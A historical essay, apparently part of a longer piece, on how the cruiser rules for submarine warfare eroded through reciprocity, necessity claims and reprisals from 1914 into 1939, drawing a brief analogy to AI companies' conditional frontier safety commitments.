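# How restraints on a new technology erode under competition and reciprocity: submarine cruiser rules and AI safety commitments

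## What the cruiser rules required and how a restraint can wear away

Cruiser rules, or prize rules, are the part of the law of naval war that protects merchant ships from warships. They require a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it, and make sure the people aboard are safe before sinking it. "Cruiser" used to mean any warship sent out alone to hunt merchant ships. The rules began as custom in the age of sail, and diplomats and jurists wrote them down in the years before the First World War. Germany's submarines entered both world wars under some version of the rules, but in both wars Germany switched to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning and without providing for the people aboard. The United States did the same from its first day of fighting Japan.

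The rules are a behavioral restraint, meaning a limit on how people use or develop a technology rather than a ban on having it. Such limits are hard to keep in a contest, because each side can gain by breaking them and fears that the other will break them first. Since 2023, the companies building the most capable AI systems have made similar promises, though in a commercial race rather than a war. The submarine case is documented well enough to trace in some detail how a limit accepted by every major navy broke down.

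### A lawful stop

No single code bound every navy in 1914. The leading naval powers had signed the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909) in London, stating that its rules matched the generally recognized principles of international law. Michael Crawford, a historian at the US Naval History and Heritage Command, notes that none of them ratified it. The *Manual of the Laws of Naval War* (1913), written by the Institute of International Law, a scholarly body, had no binding force. Together, though, the two texts give a fair picture of what a careful officer would have thought the law was.

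To stop a merchant ship, a warship hoisted its flag, with a light above it at night, and fired a blank charge as a warning. If the merchant ship kept going, the warship put a shot across its bow. Crawford notes that a warship could approach under false colors but had to show its own flag before firing into a merchant ship. The merchant captain answered by hoisting a flag and halting. The warship then sent over a launch with an officer, who boarded with only two or three men and examined the ship's papers. If the papers were incomplete or suspicious, the officer could search the ship, and had to ask the captain to cooperate.

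The officer looked for different things depending on the ship's flag. An enemy merchant ship could be captured whatever it carried. A neutral ship was generally safe unless it was running a blockade, serving the enemy or carrying contraband, meaning goods useful to the enemy's war effort. Under the 1909 declaration, arms and explosives were contraband if bound for enemy territory. Food, fuel and clothing counted only if they were going to the enemy's armed forces or government, and raw cotton, rubber and metal ores did not count at all. If contraband made up more than half of a neutral ship's cargo, the captor could confiscate both the ship and the contraband. Otherwise, the master might be able to hand over the contraband and sail on.

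A successful search normally ended in capture. The officer sealed the papers, listed the people on board and put a prize crew on the ship to sail it to port, where a national court for such cases, called a prize court, decided whether the capture was lawful. Both texts allowed the captor to sink the ship only when sparing it would endanger the warship or its current operation, and both required the captor first to put everyone aboard in safety and take off the relevant papers. A captor who sank a neutral ship and could not prove that sinking it was necessary owed compensation, even if the ship would have been a lawful prize.

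The rules already had a necessity clause, which excused the captor from bringing the ship to port but did not allow the captor to leave the people aboard to drown.

The meaning of safety was less clear. The submarine rule, as stated in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), does not count the ship's own boats as safe unless, in the sea and weather at the time, land is near or another vessel is in a position to take people aboard. The 1909 and 1913 texts have no such test, so commanders could read them more loosely.

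Under the rules as governments put them into treaty form in 1930, a merchant ship could forfeit its protection by "persistent refusal to stop on being duly summoned" or "active resistance to visit or search", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). The US government had taken much the same position in June 1915, after a German submarine sank the British liner Lusitania. Under its *Second U.S. Protest over the Sinking of the Lusitania*, the people aboard could lose their protection only if the ship forcibly resisted or kept fleeing after an order to stop. All of these exceptions depend on what a ship does after the summons. The 1913 manual expressly let private vessels defend themselves against attack, but none of the exceptions covers a ship that carries a gun and has not yet used it, and this gap proved serious.

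### The submarine's limits

A surface cruiser could follow these rules easily. It was usually faster than its target and far better armed, and it had men to spare for a prize crew and room for prisoners. It could safely lie stopped for an hour while an officer read a cargo list. Robert Tucker, a legal scholar whose 1955 commentary Crawford quotes, argued that the immunity of merchant ships had always rested on this imbalance. In his view, warships could hold their fire because merchant ships posed no serious threat to them and were separate from the military effort.

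A submarine had almost none of these advantages. In *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, the legal scholar W. T. Mallison describes the submarine of both world wars as essentially a surface torpedo boat with a limited ability to submerge. It ran on engines on the surface and on batteries underwater. A German oceangoing boat of the First World War could stay under for 24 to 32 hours at about five knots, or about 120 to 160 nautical miles, and a short burst at full speed cut that range sharply. On the surface, most of these boats made 10 to 14 knots, compared with 28 to 30 for a destroyer, and some merchant ships could outrun them too.

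A submarine's hull was thin, so a merchant ship could sink it by ramming, and one shell hole could leave it unable to dive. It relied on staying hidden for protection, but to stop a ship lawfully it had to surface, signal, and wait within gun range of a ship whose intentions its crew did not know. Britain exploited this with decoys called Q-ships, warships disguised as merchant ships. A submarine that tried to visit and search one, in Mallison's words, "became a nearly helpless object of attack".

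The crew was small as well, a few dozen men who were all needed to work the boat. The U.S. government's *U.S. Protest over the Sinking of the Lusitania* (1915), sent six days after the sinking, set out the consequences. Submarine officers could not in practice visit a ship, examine its cargo, or make a prize of it. With no prize crew to put aboard, they could not sink it without leaving everyone "to the mercy of the sea in her small boats". The note added that Washington understood Germany to admit all this.

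The US government held that submarines should not attack merchant ships if they could not follow the cruiser rules. The German government held that the law should change instead. In January 1916 Arthur Zimmermann, a senior official in the German foreign ministry, told the US ambassador that the arrival of the submarine had made this necessary.

Neither position quite fits Germany's own instructions. The German prize code of 1916, reproduced in the U.S. Naval War College's *International Law Documents*, has special articles for submarines attacking trade under prize rules. A submarine could skip the blank charge and immediately fire a live shell across the bows, since a blank was hard to recognize at a distance. It could order the merchant ship to bring its papers over by boat instead of sending a boarding party. If the ship was plainly an enemy and the submarine could not bring it in, the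 commander could skip the search and signal the crew to abandon ship within a reasonable time. These articles kept the warning and the crew's chance to leave the ship, but dropped most of the other requirements. They did not settle how safe the boats had to be, which was Washington's main concern. Still, they are evidence that a submarine could follow a reduced form of the rules, at some risk to itself, and that the German navy knew how.

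### Three ways a restraint wears away

Reciprocity means making one's own restraint depend on the other side's. Mallison treats it as the main support for the laws of war, arguing that belligerents obey because they think obedience serves their interests and that no set of rules can bind one side alone for long. Diplomats made the same assumption. The Lyttelton Times (1916) reported that when US Secretary of State Robert Lansing proposed rules for submarine warfare in January 1916, he asked each power to accept them on condition that its enemies did the same. This is a conditional commitment, a promise whose text allows a party to relax it if rivals do not keep a similar one. Because each side's restraint depends on the other's, reciprocity can also spread a breach.

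A *necessity claim* is the argument that keeping a rule would do so much harm, through defeat or lost position, that breaking it is justified. It can be made even when the enemy has done nothing wrong. By Crawford's account, the German government recognized that sinking ships without warning went against traditional law but pleaded its vital interests, as Britain did in defending its illegal blockade. Lawyers have tried to limit such claims. Mallison quotes a standard treatise that allowed any amount and kind of force needed to overpower the enemy, and objects that this principle would remove every substantive limit. He prefers the wording of the US Navy's manual, which permits only force "not otherwise prohibited by the laws of war".

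To show that a claim of necessity drove a decision, a historian needs a record from the time in which the people deciding estimate what they would lose by complying and act because of it. A public plea made afterward is much weaker evidence, since anyone who wants out of a rule has reason to exaggerate its burden. The size of that burden can also be disputed at the time. In the telegram *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, Zimmermann complained that the terms under discussion made Germany give up submarine war. The ambassador, James Gerard, replied "Not at all" and said Germany could go on using submarines if it gave warning and put passengers and crew in safety, as it had already agreed to do. They disagreed about how useful submarines would remain under the rules, which a historian can check against what submarines sank while following them.

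*Tit-for-tat erosion* is the loss of a restraint through a series of violations, each presented as a response to the last. In war, a state can justify an otherwise unlawful act as a belligerent reprisal, meant to make the enemy return to the law. A reprisal should therefore end when the enemy's violation ends. In practice, Mallison observes, Germany defended its submarine zones as a reprisal for British illegalities, while Britain justified its own naval measures by citing German ones.

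Showing this mechanism requires a dated series of violations, each responding to the last, with dates for the planning as well as the acts. If a navy drew up its campaign before the provocation it later cited, the provocation was a pretext. It also helps to know whether either side ever stepped back when the other did. Some apparent violations may be noise, meaning accidents or misread actions that make a complying party look like a violator. The German prize code describes one example. Submarines sometimes stopped a ship and then dived to approach it more safely. The merchant captain, seeing the submarine vanish, assumed the ship was free to go and got under way, which looked through the periscope like an attempt to escape. The code instructed commanders not to treat this as an escape attempt unless they had first told the ship what they meant to do.

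*Post hoc tolerance* means leaving a violation unpunished, or accepting it as normal, after it has become common practice. One sign of it is a finding of breach with no penalty. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War, on charges that included unrestricted submarine warfare, but the Lieber Institute notes that his ten-year sentence included no time for it. The other sign is a rule that lawyers rewrite to fit what navies do. Mallison thinks states invoked reprisals at sea so often that reprisals took on a "legislative function", updating old doctrine to fit new methods of war. Tolerance comes too late to explain a first breach, but it can make the next one seem less risky to people who know how the last one ended.

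### Explanations that compete with erosion

The rule may have been breached, and then breached more widely, because it was badly designed rather than because competition wore it down. Tucker's argument suggests this: once merchant ships carried guns and served the war effort, the conditions that had made their immunity workable were gone, and no warship of any type could be expected to hold its fire. If so, breaches should rise and fall with physical conditions, such as the number of armed merchant ships, however well the enemy behaved. The 1916 prize code is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, that the rule was impossible to keep, because commanders could adapt it.

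Another possibility is that the violator never meant to keep the rule and complied only while doing so had no disadvantage. Evidence of this would be orders or war plans for unrestricted attack made before any provocation or serious estimate of need. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a claim of necessity, because a government can sincerely intend to keep a rule and still have a plan for dropping it.

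Alternatively, an organization's habits may have driven the breach. Navies train for certain kinds of fighting and keep fighting that way. In the Second World War, habit led Japan's navy away from attacking trade. Its doctrine held that enemy warships were the targets that mattered, Mallison writes, and it used its submarines to hunt them, shell coasts and supply cut-off garrisons. This gave Allied merchant ships some relief, for reasons unrelated to law or fear of retaliation. If habit also explains breaches, navies with different habits should behave differently under similar pressures, and each should keep to its habits even when doing so harms it.

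### The counterpart in AI

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable AI models and on what it will do at stated danger levels. A typical framework names a capability, such as giving a novice real help toward a biological weapon, and commits the company to tightening security or holding back a release if tests find it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Keeping such a promise can delay a release by months while a competitor ships, so developers have treated the value of their own restraint as depending partly on whether rivals share it. Some have written this into their frameworks as a conditional commitment. The alternative is a common rule that binds all the main competitors at once, which the cruiser rules at least attempted to be. A framework is weaker because the company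 it binds also writes it and can usually amend it without asking anyone else.

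## The record from 1914 to 1918: armed merchant ships, reprisals and the first collapse

In October 1914 the German submarine U-17 stopped the British steamer Glitra off Norway, let the crew get into their boats, sank the ship and towed the boats toward the shore. The Glitra was the first British merchant ship sunk by a submarine, and its crew survived. Less than four months later, Germany announced that it would destroy British merchant ships without first letting their crews leave, and by February 1917 its submarines were sinking ships of almost any flag on sight. Each government issued notes and orders that blamed the other for its own steps, and readers can check these explanations against the dates of the documents.

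### Blockade and war zone

Britain restricted trade first, though without sinking merchant ships. It cut Germany off from overseas supplies at the outbreak of war and extended its contraband list until it included even food, despite the limits in the 1909 declaration. In November 1914 the Admiralty declared the North Sea a military area, citing German minelaying. Ships that ignored the navy's instructions there sailed at their own risk. Germany complained that year, in a protest reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, that British practice made lawful neutral trade in food "practically illusory".

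The *German Admiralty Declaration, 4 February 1915* made all the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone from 18 February. Within a week, the United States insisted in a reply, printed in Teaching American History's *Strict Accountability* (1915), that a warship's right over neutral vessels on the high seas was normally limited to visit and search.

The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, defended the declaration in a note of 16 February, which Gerard forwarded to Washington. Jagow called this reprisal self-defense against a British attempt to starve a civilian population, and said it was adopted "under the strongest compulsion of national self-preservation". He also made a conditional commitment that Berlin would "draw the necessary conclusions" if the United States could get the belligerents to observe the 1909 declaration, so that food and industrial raw materials reached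 Germany.

The blockade came before the war zone, so the German complaint had substance. But the navy also had its own reasons for wanting the campaign. The historian Holger Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* recounts that Grand Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office, had already threatened a submarine blockade of Britain in an interview published in December 1914. On 24 January 1915 the German fleet lost a large cruiser at the Dogger Bank, and the fleet's commander lost his post. His successor, Admiral Hugo von Pohl, gave up raids by big ships, and the British Naval Staff's *Home Waters, Part IV* (1925) describes the months that followed as a war of minor forces against trade. Pohl issued the war-zone declaration on the day he left the admiralty staff for the fleet. According to Tirpitz, in *Alfred von Tirpitz on German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain*,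 Pohl rushed it out to have his own name on it. Tirpitz resented not being consulted, so his account is hostile, but the date of the declaration is consistent with it.

In the early summer of 1914, before any British provocation, a German naval lieutenant estimated that an offensive against shipping around Britain would need at least 222 submarines. But the navy did not build them, and it opened the campaign with 21, many of them out of service. That looks more like improvisation than a settled plan to break the rules.

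Britain answered with an order of 11 March 1915, which The London Gazette (1915) published four days later. In it, Britain cited the German declaration, claimed an "unquestionable right of retaliation", and set out to stop all goods from reaching or leaving Germany. Ships bound for German ports had to unload in British or Allied ones, where the authorities could buy the goods or return them to their owners. Britain promised to do this without risk to neutral ships or noncombatant lives.

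Meanwhile the United States had asked both sides to agree on limits for the war at sea. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied on 13 March, two days after the retaliation order. *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* contains the full text sent to Washington. Grey said the Germans had shown no readiness to stop sinking merchant ships by submarine or laying mines on the high seas, and he called the British measures a "natural and necessary consequence" of German methods. Each government blamed the other for offending first. Berlin cited Britain's detention of a food cargo, and Grey replied that German warships had already sunk merchant ships by then, including an American one carrying wheat. The criticisms of British conduct that Grey listed covered mines and food but not the November declaration of the North Sea as a military area.

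Neither measure was a convincing reprisal. The British order had no provision for lifting it if Germany withdrew the war zone. Grey also gave a second justification that did not depend on German conduct, arguing that any effective blockade could lawfully stop food and quoting two German chancellors in support. Jagow's note did set out terms for German restraint, but they required Britain to give up most of the blockade. The sequence of events fits tit-for-tat erosion, but both navies already wanted to do much of what they said the enemy had driven them to do.

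### How guns made a lawful stop dangerous

The Naval Staff history lists the arming of merchant ships, and general instructions to their captains, among British preparations between 4 and 18 February 1915. Some ships already had guns, and Germany complained that Britain had supplied shipowners with guns and ammunition before the war. The instructions alarmed the Germans as much as the guns did. A German warning to Dutch shippers, reported in *Germans Not to Respect Flags*, listed orders to ram submarines, overpower boarding parties and fly neutral flags. Jagow concluded in his note that in most cases a search would no longer be possible, because a disguised British ship might destroy a submarine that tried to search it.

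A submarine could surface and stop an unarmed, obedient ship in reasonable safety. But if the ship had a gun at the stern, or a captain with orders to ram, the stop could be fatal to the submarine, and its commander could not tell which kind of ship he faced until it was too late. He could avoid the danger entirely by staying underwater and firing a torpedo, so these British defenses were most dangerous to the submarines that gave warning.

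The British position made sense too. Germany had announced that it would sink British ships without warning, so their captains had good reason to run, shoot or ram. A gun also forced submarines to dive and rely on torpedoes. But a ship that fled or resisted lost its protection, so a standing order to do either gave the Germans an argument for treating every British ship as a resister. Each ship they sank without warning then strengthened the British case for more guns, and this cycle could continue even if both sides acted in good faith.

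Accidents could also lead to reprisals. In the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Spring Rice)*, Washington worried that a zealous captain with a naval gun and a trained crew might, in the excitement of the moment, attack a warship without orders. The submarine's navy would have had no way to tell whether the attack was official policy.

In the first month of the 1915 campaign, a merchant ship rammed a submarine in the Channel. On 28 March a submarine surfaced and stopped the British passenger ship Falaba, but eyewitnesses said it gave everyone aboard only about ten minutes to leave before firing a torpedo. An American died. On 2 April, with Tirpitz's encouragement, Kaiser Wilhelm II sent secret instructions stressing the danger of surfacing to attack. On 7 May the submarine U-20 torpedoed the liner Lusitania without warning off Ireland. The ship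 sank in 18 minutes, killing 1,197 of the 1,960 people aboard, including about 128 Americans.

Britain's decoy ships, the Q-ships, made it even riskier for submarines to stop ships as the rules required, since the decoys worked only against a submarine that surfaced and came close. They had their first successes in June 1915. On 19 August the decoy Baralong, flying the American flag, approached the submarine U-27 as it shelled the steamer Nicosian, whose crew had already taken to the boats. The Baralong raised the British ensign and sank the submarine, and the Baralong's men then shot German survivors in the water and aboard the Nicosian. Germany demanded that Britain try them for murder. Britain offered an inquiry only if it also covered German killings from the same few days, and no inquiry took place. In September the Baralong destroyed another submarine that had stopped a steamer.

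Arming merchant ships made it riskier for submarines to follow the cruiser rules, but not prohibitively so. In February 1916 Germany listed 19 cases in which merchant ships had attacked submarines. That was enough to make a commander cautious, but submarines were stopping and sinking ships on the surface throughout this period and continued to do so through 1916.

### The American offer to disarm

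On 18 January 1916, Lansing proposed both that submarines observe the rules on warning and rescue and that merchant ships carry no guns. According to a later German memorandum reproduced by the Office of the Historian, he argued that all arming of merchant ships now appeared to be offensive. If so, the old legal distinction between defensive and offensive guns no longer held, because submarines were the only enemy an armed merchant ship was likely to meet.

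The proposal failed first in London. Grey told Page, the American ambassador, that it favored the Germans wholly, in theory and in practice. Page, who was strongly sympathetic to Britain, reported that Grey spoke "as one speaks of a great calamity". The concessions were unequal. Britain had thousands of merchant ships at risk and would have to give up a defense it already had, while Germany had few merchant ships at sea and would give up only a method of attack. Germany could also resume that method with a single order, long before Britain could put guns back on its ships.

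Germany then made agreement harder by announcing on 10 February, before the Allies had formally answered, that it would treat armed merchant ships as warships from the end of the month. It adopted the part of Lansing's argument that suited it without accepting the matching restraint. President Woodrow Wilson, by contrast, asserted two weeks later that Americans had the right to travel on armed merchant ships. The Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1916, Supplement* dates the Allied governments' refusals to 23 March. Japan also refused, as Chinda informed Lansing in *The Japanese Ambassador (Chinda) to the Secretary of State*.

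Grey later wrote in his memoirs, which Time's *Graveyard Parade* summarizes, that the Allies depended so completely on American supplies that they would have had to accept any terms Washington insisted on. He was writing in hindsight, and Page had reported a belief in London that Britain was building spare munitions plants in case American supplies stopped. Still, the United States was the one power that could have enforced a bargain on both sides, and it chose not to press it on Britain.

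### Restraint restored

Washington pressed Germany, and Germany gave way more than once. After the Lusitania, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg obtained a secret order sparing passenger ships. On the day of the Baralong killings a submarine sank the liner Arabic, again killing Americans. Germany then pledged publicly, on 1 September and 5 October 1915, that submarines would not sink liners without warning and without regard for the lives of those aboard. It still did not concede the legal point. In January 1916 the German ambassador drafted a statement admitting liability for the Americans lost on the Lusitania but not that sinking the ship was illegal, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation* (1916).

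The clearest reversal came that spring. On 24 March, a day after the Allies rejected the disarmament plan, a submarine torpedoed the Channel steamer Sussex and killed about 50 people. On 18 April the United States threatened to break off relations unless Germany abandoned its methods of submarine warfare. Germany's reply of 4 May, known as the Sussex pledge, promised to observe visit and search and to ensure the safety of people aboard the ships it destroyed. But Germany reserved its freedom to reconsider if the United States failed to get Britain to follow the law again as well. Wilson's government accepted the promise on 8 May but said it regarded the assurances as unconditional, so the two governments understood the commitment differently from its first week.

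Submarines resumed operating under the rules and roughly kept to them until the end of January 1917. The restraints had eroded a long way by the spring of 1916, and an outside power reversed this by attaching serious consequences to violations. Reciprocity between the belligerents had little to do with the reversal. Britain did not relax its blockade in return. In July 1916 Britain and France withdrew all recognition of the 1909 declaration, and Britain extended its blacklist of firms to American companies.

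Restraint was only partly restored. Germany had argued in February 1916 that its earlier pledges did not protect armed ships. Between late October and mid-November 1916 the United States raised new sinkings with Germany, and in January 1917 the submarine campaign killed 245 people on British merchant ships. By then the restraint depended only on Germany's judgment that further sinkings were not worth a war with the United States.

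### The Holtzendorff memorandum

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the admiralty staff, tried to change that calculation. He sent a memorandum on 22 December to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the army's chief of staff, arguing that Germany had to win by August 1917 because a longer war would exhaust everyone and end badly for Germany. Britain held the Allies together and depended on its shipping. Holtzendorff estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, counting neutral vessels, and compared what submarines could do to it in five months under each set of rules. Readers can reconstruct his arithmetic from the figures in the memorandum.

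| Forecast for five months | Restricted campaign | Unrestricted campaign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sunk per month | 400,000 tons | 600,000 tons |
| Total sunk | 2.0 million tons | 3.0 million tons |
| Neutral shipping frightened away | none counted | about 1.2 million tons |
| Total loss to Britain | 2.0 million tons | about 4.2 million tons |
| Share of British supply shipping | about 18% | about 39% |

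Holtzendorff argued that Britain could not bear a loss of 39 percent and would sue for peace within five months. A poor world harvest made the timing unusually good, since Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia. He thought that limiting attacks without warning to armed ships would not be enough, because at best it would make up for the sinkings Germany would otherwise lose as more ships carried guns.

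Under the memorandum's projections, the unrestricted campaign would sink a million tons more than the restricted one and keep another 1.2 million tons away by frightening neutral owners. Fear therefore accounted for more than half of the extra damage, which is why the memorandum's plan was to begin the campaign on the day it was announced, leaving neutrals no time to prepare. In his 1915 note, Jagow had presented terror among neutrals as an unfortunate side effect, but it was now an essential part of the plan.

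Holtzendorff argued that war with the United States was serious enough to justify every step to avoid it, but that the fear of it "should not overawe us at the crucial moment". He expected that American troops would lack ships to cross in and that American money could not replace sunken tonnage. Germany's leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare on 9 January 1917 and announced on 31 January that it would start the next day.

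This claim of necessity is unusually well documented. Before the decision, the people making it had a written estimate of what they were losing by following the rules, and Herwig finds that even opponents based their arguments on its figures. But the claim was about what was necessary to win by a certain date, and the navy had made similar promises before. In 1915 its leaders had suggested that submarines might make Britain conciliatory in six weeks. Early in 1916 they promised peace within six months. In a secret memorandum of February 1916, reported by The Spectator (1917), the treasury secretary Karl Helfferich objected that the navy had not proved its assumption and that the American reaction might hurt Germany more than submarines could hurt Britain. Herwig also describes other motives, including anger at the blockade and the navy's need to justify itself after its battle fleet had spent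 most of the war in port.

The armed ships, by contrast, look like a pretext at this stage. On 10 January, the day after the decision, Germany submitted a new memorandum on treating armed merchant ships as warships (Office of the Historian, *German memorandum, submitted January 10, on the treatment of armed merchant ships*). It still quoted Lansing's abandoned argument from the year before, and Holtzendorff had already said that a campaign aimed at armed ships would be inadequate.

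The memorandum's forecast of sinkings was very good. Herwig gives an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. In *The Merchant Navy*, the British official history, Hurd (1929) puts losses from all causes, under all flags, at 881,000 tons in April 1917. That month an American admiral asked Sir John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, what could be done, and Jellicoe could see no solution.

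The forecast of British collapse was wrong. Germany's experts had assumed that Britain's economy was too rigid to adapt, but the British adapted it. They mixed other grains into bread, plowed up grassland, introduced mild rationing and gave grain priority on the remaining ships. Four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed. Neutral countries also kept trading with Britain, and Germany soon had to make agreements allowing its European neighbors to do so. From the summer of 1917, merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in escorted convoys, which Holtzendorff's staff had dismissed as easier targets for submarines. Only 393 of 95,000 convoyed ships were lost. The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and by the summer of 1918 10,000 of its soldiers were landing in France each day.

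### Were the rules unworkable?

The best evidence against that claim is in Holtzendorff's own figures. Submarines had sunk an average of 400,000 tons a month in the two months before the memorandum, under the restrictions that followed the Sussex pledge. The monthly average was about 57 percent higher in the first four months of unrestricted warfare and about 27 percent higher in the next two. Part of that increase came from a larger fleet, which Herwig puts at an average of 58 submarines in 1916 and 111 on 1 February 1917. But a restricted campaign would probably have grown harder as more merchant ships carried guns, so 400,000 tons may not have been sustainable. The rules put Germany at a substantial disadvantage, but its submarines could still do a great deal of damage while following them.

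Through 1916, submarines did most of their sinking on the surface, roughly according to the rules, typically with a deck gun or explosive charges after the crew had left. From February 1917, the torpedo fired without warning became the standard weapon. Before then, commanders had often followed the rules by choice. Arno Spindler, the German rear admiral who wrote the official history of the submarine war, concluded that they did so in British waters for purely military reasons. A submarine carried few torpedoes and many shells, so a commander who stopped ships on the surface could sink more of them before going home. Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière, one of the most successful commanders of the war, worked mainly this way.

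Loosening the rules did not always help Germany, even in the short run. After the kaiser's secret instructions of April 1915 discouraged submarines from surfacing, the number of ships sunk did not rise, and 6 of the 17 sunk that month were neutral.

Those 400,000 tons a month had also come without an American declaration of war. Holtzendorff admitted that Britain's loss of about a fifth of its ocean trade would have "very disturbing results" for its food supply, but he thought it would not force a surrender by August. Germany's official naval history later criticized the wartime admiralty for not making full use of a submarine campaign under the prize rules.

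## The record from 1919 to 1945: the rules restated, then abandoned

After the war, Britain wanted to abolish the submarine. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, its delegate, Lord Lee, called it "a weapon of murder and piracy" and denied that Britain had any selfish motive, according to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. But Britain had a huge merchant fleet to protect, and its surface navy would have gained from abolition. France, Italy and Japan opposed the idea. So did the American delegation's advisers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, although Washington did not have to take a clear position because the other three countries were opposed. All five governments did agree to condemn the way Germany had used its submarines.

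The U.S. State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), signed on 6 February, restated the cruiser rules as established law and required a submarine that could not follow them to let the merchant ship go. Any country that caught a violator could try that person "as if for an act of piracy", even if a superior had ordered the attack. The signatories also conceded the "practical impossibility" of using submarines against trade without breaking the rules, so they promised one another not to use submarines against trade at all.

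The 1922 Washington treaty on submarines was much stronger than the prewar rules because it threatened individual officers with punishment and did not depend on judging each sinking separately. But all five signatories had to ratify it, and France never did. The legal database lagen.nu's *Washington Treaty on Submarines and Noxious Gases, 1922* (1922) attributes the failure to doubts about the submarine provisions.

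The same powers met in London in 1930. By then the United States supported abolishing submarines, the Lieber Institute notes, but the conference again let navies keep them. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty dropped both the piracy clause and the ban on attacking trade, and required submarines to obey the same law as surface warships. No warship could sink a merchant ship without having "first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and nearby land or vessels made them safe.

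Germany had broken the rule and lost, and the victors restated it because they did not want German practice to become the new law. Robertson observes in *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* that the drafters of each of these treaties were trying to codify existing custom. Restating old law also demanded nothing new of governments, so they could sign it more easily than a ban. But they were relying on a rule that had just failed, and eight years earlier they had said that submarines could not follow it in practice when attacking trade.

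France and Italy did not ratify the 1930 treaty either, so Article 22 at first bound only Britain, the United States and Japan. The rest of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936). To bring in more countries, the powers drew up a separate protocol that repeated the article word for word. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1936) authorized the London embassy to sign it in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Atherton)*. Eleven governments, including France and Italy, signed on 6 November 1936. Germany joined on 23 November, according to the UK government's *Submarine Warfare 1936 Status list*. By July 1938, a total of 37 countries had joined after the signing, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

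Germany had already made the same promise in June 1935, during naval talks with Britain. Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that Germany would follow the rules whether or not other powers did (Hansard, 1935). The Sussex pledge, by contrast, had been conditional. Aneurin Bevan, a Labour member, asked whether a nation close to defeat would keep to the agreement if breaking it could bring victory. Eyres Monsell replied that this would mean "a policy of despair", in which no one could make a treaty with anyone. His reply did not answer Bevan's question, which described a claim of necessity much like Holtzendorff's.

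The rule faced one test before 1939, during the Spanish Civil War, when submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning. Italy and Germany were supporting General Franco, but the other leading European powers responded with the Nyon Agreement, under which their navies would counterattack and, if possible, destroy any submarine that attacked a neutral ship in violation of the protocol. Britain and France could enforce the rule this way because they were not fighting in the war and gave up no advantage by upholding it.

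### What Article 22 left open

While delegates were drafting the 1922 treaty, the Italian delegate Carlo Schanzer asked for a definition of a merchant ship. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, replied that no term in international law "had been better understood" and that defining it would only cause confusion. The 1930 and 1936 texts do not define the term either.

Article 22 also did not resolve the problem from 1915 that a merchant ship could carry a gun and keep its protection. Radio had become more important since then. A captain who reported a submarine's position was not resisting a search in the ordinary sense, but the report could bring aircraft or destroyers while the submarine waited on the surface for the crew to leave.

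Article 22 has no exception for convoys, although both sides at the Nuremberg trial of Dönitz accepted that a merchant ship under naval escort gave up its right to be stopped and searched before being attacked. The article also doesn't mention declared war zones. The delegates knew that Germany had used such zones in the First World War, so a lawyer could argue that their silence left the zones illegal. Mallison and Mallison think the silence was equally consistent with the zones being lawful.

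In *Execute Against Japan*, a history of the American decision to abandon the rules, Holwitt (2009) puts much of the blame on these treaties. Holwitt argues that the treaties made it impossible for submarines to follow the cruiser rules because they did not prohibit armed merchant ships. "Impossible" is too strong, since German submarines had sunk a great deal of shipping under restrictions in late 1916. But aircraft and better radio had since made it more dangerous for a submarine to stay on the surface.

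### The Athenia

German submarine commanders entered the Second World War with orders to follow the rules, and the navy had put the 1936 protocol into the prize code it gave them. They received the orders as they put to sea in August 1939, and Dönitz repeated them by radio on 3 September. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, explains that Hitler hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States and remembered how unrestricted submarine warfare had hurt Germany in the First World War.

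On the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner Athenia without warning about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The commander, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an auxiliary cruiser, a merchant ship converted for naval use, because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that the liner was neither zigzagging nor unlit. The evening was clear, and U-30 came close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Legro doubts that Lemp knowingly attacked a passenger liner, but thinks the submarine service's aggressive training made such a mistake likely.

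The sinking of the Athenia was therefore noise, an attack that broke orders but looked like policy. Britain concluded that it was deliberate, which was reasonable because Germany had sunk liners in the First World War and already had 18 submarines around the British Isles. The German government then denied responsibility, and the navy altered U-30's log. In 1915 Germany had answered American protests over the Arabic with a public pledge to spare liners. This time it hid its responsibility, and so gave up its best chance to show Britain that the commander had disobeyed orders.

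Britain responded with defensive measures, some of which Legro considers violations of the spirit, if not the letter, of the protocol. German submarine officers cited those measures when they asked their superiors for more freedom to attack. Although the sinking of the Athenia may have hastened these measures, Britain had prepared much of its response before the war. A handbook it gave merchant captains in 1938 allowed them to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and Britain's later instructions stated that the enemy had done so.

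### The German relaxations of autumn 1939

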